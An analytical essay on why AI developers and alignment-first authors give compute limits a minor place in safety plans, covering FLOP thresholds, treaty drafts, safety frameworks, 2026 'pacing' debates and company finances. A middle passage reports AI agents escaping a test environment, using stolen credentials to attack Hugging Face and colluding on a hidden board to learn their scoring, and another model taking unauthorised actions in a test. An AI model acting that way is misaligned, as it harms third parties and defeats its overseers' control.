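# Why AI developers and alignment-first authors give compute limits a secondary place

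## What does it mean to restrict compute, and who proposes it?

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and the models became more capable as it grew. People who fear what advanced AI may do have therefore asked whether governments could slow AI development, or stop it at some point, by limiting compute. Several have drafted detailed plans based on such limits.

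The companies that build the most capable models have mostly planned for safety by means other than restricting compute. So have many researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Explanations range from commercial interest to honest doubt that limits could work. These explanations are hard to judge partly because people use "restricting compute" for measures that have little in common.

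### Why regulators look at chips

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can make another, but compute is hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave what has become the usual account of why this matters. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Compute is also easy to count, and very few companies make the chips.

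*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, traces the supply chain for advanced AI chips to a few firms. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them. Chip design is nearly as concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to Nvidia, 18% to Google and 11% to Amazon. A regulator who wanted to track new AI chips from the factory could start with fewer than a dozen firms.

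Another advantage of limiting compute is that a developer can work out how much a training run will take before it begins, whereas nobody can reliably say what a model will be able to do until it exists.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip or a data centre has a speed in FLOP per second, much as a journey has a distance and a car has a speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much compute. The standard estimate for a language model is:

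C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying the parameter by a value and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations, and working backwards to find how the parameter should change takes about four more.

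The European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines for AI providers, one of which uses the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a "Model A" with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

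The Commission's other way of estimating compute starts from the hardware. Its "Model H" has only 1 billion parameters but trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and the Commission puts its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so the same hours at full speed would come to about twice the Commission's figure, but chips in a real run are idle for much of the time. Model H is about a quarter of the size of Model A and took nearly nine times the compute, so a model's size can be a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

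Counts of training compute differ in what they include. Many estimates cover only the final run of basic training (pre-training), while the EU also counts the compute used to fine-tune a model and generate artificial training data. A regulator who sets a compute threshold has to specify which of these it covers.

### Five measures that share a name

Export controls are government rules on which countries and firms may buy or use advanced chips. The United States uses them against China. They restrict foreign buyers and close a market to chip sellers, but they don't limit what American developers can train, and they weaken the competition those developers face.

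A compute threshold imposes duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a set amount. The EU has two thresholds. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25, it presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it. None of these rules limits how much compute a developer can use if it meets its duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends thresholds as a filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely.

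A ceiling on training runs makes it illegal to use more than a set amount of compute in a single run, but a developer can still do as many smaller runs as it can afford. A research compute cap restricts those smaller runs by limiting the share of a company's compute that may go to making its models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for instance, suggests a rule that would allow about 5% for that purpose. The two measures can be combined. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute, with a ceiling on single runs as a backstop against evasion.

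A full halt stops all improvement of leading models, including those that companies keep for internal use. A research cap can amount to a full halt if it is strict enough. The AI Futures Project points out that if a government required companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, none would be left for training.

Only a ceiling, a research cap or a halt would limit an American developer's own work. The developer can support export controls and reporting thresholds, and truthfully say that it supports "compute governance", without giving up any training runs.

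### A plan built on a ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of alignment before it turned to policy, has produced the most detailed plan of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It sets out a draft treaty, article by article, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. For the treaty's purposes, superintelligence means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

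Under the treaty, anyone may start a new training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only techniques from an approved list, and the coalition's technical staff can order a pause. The treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, but allows for exceptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

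Existing models stay legal, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners may keep running them but may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

A rule about chips backs up the rule about training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility under monitoring. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, or four years at the half speed implied by the Commission's Model H. Anyone using a cluster small enough to escape the chip rule would therefore need a long time to break the training ban, though MIRI itself doubts that monitors could reliably spot clusters of this size.

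A training run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, and openly available models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) used more compute than that. MIRI did not think that even the leading models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It defends the low ceiling in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake hard. It also expects any such treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time better methods will get more out of the same compute.

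This is a reasonable argument for a low ceiling but a weaker one for this specific ceiling, since the same uncertainty would justify 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. MIRI calls the figure a best guess, admits that setting it too low would lose a great deal of value, and leaves the treaty's technical body free to propose changes.

Besides setting a ceiling on compute, the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, into training spread across scattered sites, and into the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these restrictions, but they include them because capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so a limit on compute alone would let progress continue through algorithms. Since even the strictest plan for limiting compute also limits research, a company that rejects it may be objecting to the research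 restrictions, or to Chinese inspectors in its data centres, and not to compute ceilings themselves.

### How far apart the ceilings are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on methods of checking and give no figure, and the other four give the figures below.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (FLOP per second) |
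|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

The 10^25 in the second row is less firm than it looks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms for a "pause button" on large training runs, such as chips that shut themselves down when they reach a FLOP limit. It mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures under discussion and as a point where closer scrutiny would start. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the comparison may reflect what the team intended, but the earlier paper does not commit to a ban at 10^25.

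The two highest proposed compute ceilings come from people at least as worried as MIRI about where AI is going. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep superintelligence from being built for 20 years. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues for preventing both superintelligence and AI that combines human-level generality with autonomy. In its example, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and would encourage other countries to do the same.

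Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 is a thousand times MIRI's 10^24, so if a run at MIRI's ceiling costs a million dollars, one at Aguirre's costs about a billion at the same price per operation. MIRI's limit would bind a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory, while Aguirre's would bind only a handful of very rich companies. Even one person's proposed limit can change by this much. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Miotti worked on, set its moratorium at 10^24.

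The limits on speed can matter more than the ceiling on total operations. A cluster running at Miotti's maximum of 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so a developer with one such cluster would reach the speed limit before the ceiling.

A threshold in FLOP means very little unless we know what happens to a developer that crosses it. The figure 10^25 comes up often, for example, but EU law requires paperwork and testing at that level, while Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence. MIRI would ban training runs at a tenth of that size.

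### Developers and alignment-first authors

Two groups mostly leave such ceilings out of their plans or give them a minor part. One is the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the five companies' combined share at probably less than half. A rule that applied only to these companies would therefore cover much less hardware than a rule that applied to chips.

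The other group is the alignment-first authors, who rely mainly on technical progress in alignment to make AI safe, and much less on limiting development. Some of them hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had this goal. Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. They think the plan might work if the field were far more cautious than it is now, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble.

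As those two teams show, the groups overlap, because the developers employ many of the people who do this work. But working for a developer doesn't determine a person's view of compute. Sastry and colleagues' paper has nineteen authors, five of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation. It includes physically enforced compute caps among the tools that governments might use, though its authors disagreed about which tools were desirable. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the means to deliberately slow automated AI development.

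Still, the two groups' agreement counts for less because they overlap. When a company and its own alignment researchers both pass over compute limits, they may not have reached that position independently. The company may have influenced what the researchers propose, or people who already doubted compute limits may have been more willing to work there.

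## How small a part do compute limits play in these plans?

In their published work, AI developers and alignment-first authors often discuss compute as a signal that a model needs testing, something to keep from China, or a resource their own side might run short of. They propose a ceiling on developers' own compute much less often.

### What sets off the safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all deal with dangerous models in much the same way. The company lists abilities that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has such an ability, or comes close, the company is supposed to add safeguards before going further. The size of the training run doesn't matter in itself, so a small model that could design a pathogen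 would face extra restrictions that a harmless model trained with 10^27 FLOP would not.

The early versions did use compute to decide when to test models, but they didn't cap total compute. OpenAI's first draft, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields.) Anthropic's first version set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold.

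The frameworks can still stop a company from training. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI, for example, has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it can build better controls. But whether OpenAI stops depends on how it interprets its own test results, whereas an outsider with access to the records could count the FLOP used in training.

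### Three alignment-first plans

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024. He goes through what a developer would have to get right before AI systems can do serious research, while they take over much of the work on alignment, and afterwards. He discusses compute as something Anthropic might fail to get. Bowman argues that the company's safety work depends on access to the most advanced models, so without enough compute it could lose most of its chance to contribute. He makes staying near the front close to a top priority, subject to Anthropic's safety policy. A ceiling on Anthropic's compute alone would conflict with that priority, but one that bound every developer equally would not, since Anthropic would keep its place.

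Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, asked in January 2025 what the plan would be if AI could replace top AI researchers by about 2027. His minimum goals in *What's the short timeline plan?* are that nobody can steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) and that the first AI system to greatly speed up alignment research is not secretly working against its developers. To achieve them, he wants models whose reasoning people can read, close monitoring, safeguards that hold even against a hostile model, and better tests and security. None of these measures limits compute, but that may reflect his deadline more than his opinion of compute limits. He was planning for a period of two or three years, and MIRI expects a treaty like its own to take a year or two just to come into effect.

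Joe Carlsmith gives restraint a larger role. His series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he began in 2025, relies on progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it. A compute limit would be one form of restraint. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also lists ways restraint can backfire. It may concentrate power by centralising AI development, or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly run attempt may provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Restraint can also build up an "overhang", unused potential that hits an unprepared society when the restraint ends. These objections apply to any way of slowing AI development, not just compute limits.

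### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of the company's work had passed to its Claude models. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. In a year the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark thought the trend pointed towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and said that Anthropic would expect to do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

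Favaro and Clark promise research into verification, meaning ways to check that a company or state is keeping to an agreement without relying on its word, but they do not ask for a compute limit. This is odd given the importance they attach to compute. In their account, once AI systems can improve themselves without human help, the pace of progress depends entirely on how much compute those systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it better. Favaro and Clark also list a sudden drop in the supply of compute among the shocks that could slow the whole field.

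Anthropic does not seem to have ruled out limits, since a pause is stricter than a ceiling. But the conditions for the pause are demanding. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. They would also need to agree on what starts and ends the pause, and on who decides.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule based on compute that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to an outside tester, who would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The threshold would trigger testing but not cap compute, since a developer whose model passed could train the next one with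 ten times as much. Amodei allowed that AI might soon resemble nuclear material for weapons more than cars and aeroplanes, and that governments might then need harsher rules, but he thought it too early to write them.

OpenAI also published a plan in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the electricity that reached American farms in the 1920s, which spared people a lot of labour but spread unevenly (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Seven weeks later, Pachocki signed an open letter about slowing AI down.

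Between the plan and the letter, OpenAI's models attacked another company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research model. The models broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nolan reported at the time that they were looking for the answers to the test. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a fuller account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents (models working on their own), which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring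 them. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, which calls for a pause. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, among the signatories, and says Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories did not call on anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the government to help develop "technical and governance tools" but did not choose among them, so people could sign whether they wanted a compute limit or only better tests.

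On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must now improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he read as a warning about the whole industry. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents, with the same disregard for its instructions, could take over the entire internet. The attack clearly added urgency, but it can't fully explain his change of mind, since his company had already asked in June for the option to slow down.

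Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Rationing compute could enforce the limits on progress in the second step, but Amodei does not frame them that way, and he says plainly that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he said the third step includes a firm line on export controls, so the plan does restrict China's compute.

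Within nine hours the heads of three rival developers had backed him. Berkowitz (2026) quotes them in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. In these messages, none of them committed to a particular way of slowing down. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing was popular but no one knew what it would mean in practice.

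On 29 September, 17 days after the industry's leaders had endorsed a slower pace, the White House announced its own answer, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also used the occasion to support expanding compute by building more data centres, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026).

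A detailed proposal for limiting compute was available by November. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which is independent of the developers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on research compute, with independent auditors to check how each company divides its compute. In their example, a company keeps all its chips, but the share of its compute used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year.

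Amodei (2026) takes a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, which names five principles for a law on leading AI developers: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that pacing means capability thresholds, which would block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had outrun its safety and security. Such a rule could stop a training run altogether, but it would depend on what the model could do, not on how much compute the run used. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, lists the use of capability thresholds as a disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project,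 which sees more promise in research compute caps.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own, one of which comes fairly close to a compute limit. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But it continued its other research, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If the model is even roughly right, delaying one large run does very little while the experiments behind it continue.

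### What the developers want at the end of 2026

The leading developers have made slowing down a central aim, but not a ceiling on their own compute. They accept some rules that involve compute, such as thresholds for testing and controls on exports to China. Anthropic says it would pause under the right conditions, which would limit its compute. But neither Anthropic nor Amodei has made a compute ceiling a main demand, even in documents that treat compute as one of the main drivers of progress.

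This finding is firmer for Anthropic than for the others. Amodei has written three long essays on policy since June, while Musk's contribution to the debate on 12 September was three words long and Hassabis explicitly left the details open. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could endorse a research compute cap next month without contradicting anything they said in September.

Among the alignment-first authors, Bowman and Hobbhahn don't include compute limits in their plans. Carlsmith allows for them but doesn't build his plan around them, so "secondary" is a fair description of his position.

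### Telling a reason from a motive

The developers give reasons for preferring other measures over compute limits, and their critics suspect a financial motive. A company may profit from a view that is correct, so showing that a developer has such a motive doesn't refute its reasons.

Berkowitz reports that on the night of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to start with. It is hard to say whether this meets the dare, which was a poor test anyway, because a company that honestly feared losing ground to less careful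 rivals would also wait for rules that bound everyone before slowing down. Four other questions are better tests.

People outside AI companies disagree about compute limits, so a financial interest in those companies can't be the only reason for doubting limits. MIRI and the AI Futures Project want limits, while Leicht, also an outsider, calls a pause a fraught idea and thinks many of the mechanisms for pacing are flawed. Some writers are harder to classify because they change jobs. Carlsmith began his series while working for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and later joined Anthropic, so his earlier essays are better evidence of a disinterested view than anything he writes now, even if his opinions haven't changed.

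One can also ask whether a company applies its reason equally to its rivals. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, but he proposes no matching ceiling for American developers. Whether that is inconsistent depends on the reason he gives. Preventing authoritarian states from building AI first is a consistent reason to treat China differently. But if a developer argued that compute is too poor a guide to danger to be worth limiting, that would apply equally to chips in China, and a developer who ignored it when discussing export controls would deserve suspicion.

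A third check is whether the position changes when the stated reason for it weakens. Amodei's position on slowing down in general did change. He wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that this was no longer so, and he dropped the objection. Nobody can yet run the same check on Anthropic's conditional offer to pause. If reliable verification arrives, other developers agree to stop, and Anthropic then raises a new objection, its present reason will look like a pretext. The check works only if people record what the companies said they were waiting for.

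The last question, which critics most often forget, is whether the reason counts equally against the measure that the company prefers. The complaint that compute limits are arbitrary or invite capture may also apply to the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers, because someone would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. One popular version relies on safety cases, in which a company has to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control, or else halt development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors'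 approval. If Westover is right, a developer can't reject compute limits for being arbitrary or open to capture and then propose safety cases without explaining why they would do better.

Other reasons do favour one measure over another. Better algorithms, for instance, weaken a fixed ceiling in FLOP but not a threshold based on what the model can do. Anthropic's worry about secret training runs less clearly favours one measure. Favaro and Clark write that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. But a rival that could hide a training run could presumably also hide its use of a new model during a waiting period, so the worry counts against both compute limits and waiting periods unless one is easier to check.

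## Does commercial interest explain the choice?

A company that makes its money from ever larger models has an obvious reason to dislike limits on compute, and many critics of the industry treat this as the whole explanation. But that explanation would fit any decision, since critics can say that a developer rejected a limit to protect its profits or accepted one because it cost little.

A testable version of the commercial explanation is that firms whose value depends on scaling will resist limits on their own compute and accept limits that cost them little. A developer that voluntarily accepted an expensive limit, or rejected a profitable one, would be evidence against it. So would a finding that people with no stake in these companies reject compute limits as often as people who have one. To avoid circular reasoning, anyone testing the explanation has to estimate what a limit costs before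 checking whether the company accepted it.

Dario Amodei accepts that money distorts the industry's choices. Quartz noted that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. In September he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", though the company's accounts suggest that would be hard.

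### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses grew faster, to $17.5 billion, so an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs far more than compute under its multi-year deals. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

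Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Together, these sums would cover about a quarter of the $895.4 billion.

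Anthropic can meet such commitments only if its revenue keeps multiplying or investors keep lending it money, and investors lend because they expect growth. Yet growth had already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the third quarter's revenue growth. A developer in this position needs many more customers or a better model that it can charge more for, and developers usually improve their models by using more compute.

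The commitments also suggest that Anthropic did not think governments were likely to impose a tight limit on total compute. If it had, it would hardly have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity that it might have to leave idle. Now that it has made the promise, it has a much stronger reason to oppose such a limit.

OpenAI has published no such filing, but investors have similar hopes for it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. That is about 15 times Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate, so most of the value of its shares depends on the prospect of much larger sales later.

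### What the companies lobbied for

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, made developers take a public position on a law with a compute threshold. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols, but the bill did not cap the compute they could use. The state could have sued a company over weak protocols before any harm occurred.

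In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee that it would not support the bill without changes. It did not object to the trigger itself, but it wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold over time so that the law would cover fewer models. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state body that would issue safety guidance. Anthropic proposed that companies write their own protocols and share liability if a bad one led to a catastrophe.

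Anthropic also asked legislators to delete a rule that would have made cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of compute. Of all its requests, this one is the most relevant to compute limits, because a government can't ration compute without knowing who is buying it. Anthropic's stated reason was that federal requirements already covered this. Self-interest explains this request less well than the others, since cloud companies would have had to do most of the work.

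The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought the burden was manageable for companies like itself and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones.

On the same day OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that national security was a federal matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI did not mention the compute threshold. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In the same letter, OpenAI praised President Biden's executive order, whose reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in SB 1047,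 so the figure was probably not the problem. The order required reports, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state sue developers.

Other firms with money in AI also resisted SB 1047. The investor Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Google and Meta sent him letters of concern, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back its successor, SB 53. According to KQED, SB 53 requires companies to disclose safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had asked for the same 15-day deadline in July 2024, in place of SB 1047's 72 hours.

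Commercial interest could explain why Anthropic supports a law once it becomes less burdensome. But a less burdensome rule can also be a better one, and Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. Commercial interest also doesn't explain why OpenAI opposed an amended bill that Anthropic thought worth having, since the two firms had much the same business and much the same interest in scaling.

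The split between the two companies reappeared in the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI developers, their executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Much of the money passed through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit as long as they stay independent of candidates. Sledge (2026) traces the two main networks in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First started months later to counter it and says it favours tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit spend none of it on elections.

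The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature, lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

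Some investors spent this much to stop state rules that would not have restricted their training runs, so they would presumably fight a compute ceiling at least as hard. Nobody spent the money to defeat a ceiling, because none was under consideration. This spending is still the best support in the political record for the commercial explanation, though it applies better to OpenAI's backers than to Anthropic, whose chief executive funded the other side.

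### What the pauses cost

Both companies have also paused some of their own training, though no law required it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. At the time, both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars.

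These pauses refute the strong claim that commercial interest keeps a developer from ever slowing down unless someone forces it to. They don't refute the milder version, because the companies may have given up little by pausing. Each stopped only part of its training and could use the chips for other work. Each had also just seen its models behave dangerously, and a second incident might have harmed it more than losing a few weeks of training. Nolan observes that the two seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told her that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

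OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 could be more expensive. The company said it was holding off while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's $81 billion gives an idea of how much money OpenAI has put off raising. But OpenAI can still raise money privately and sell shares later, and staying private doesn't limit its compute. It had also just suffered a major security failure, which may have given it ordinary commercial reasons to wait.

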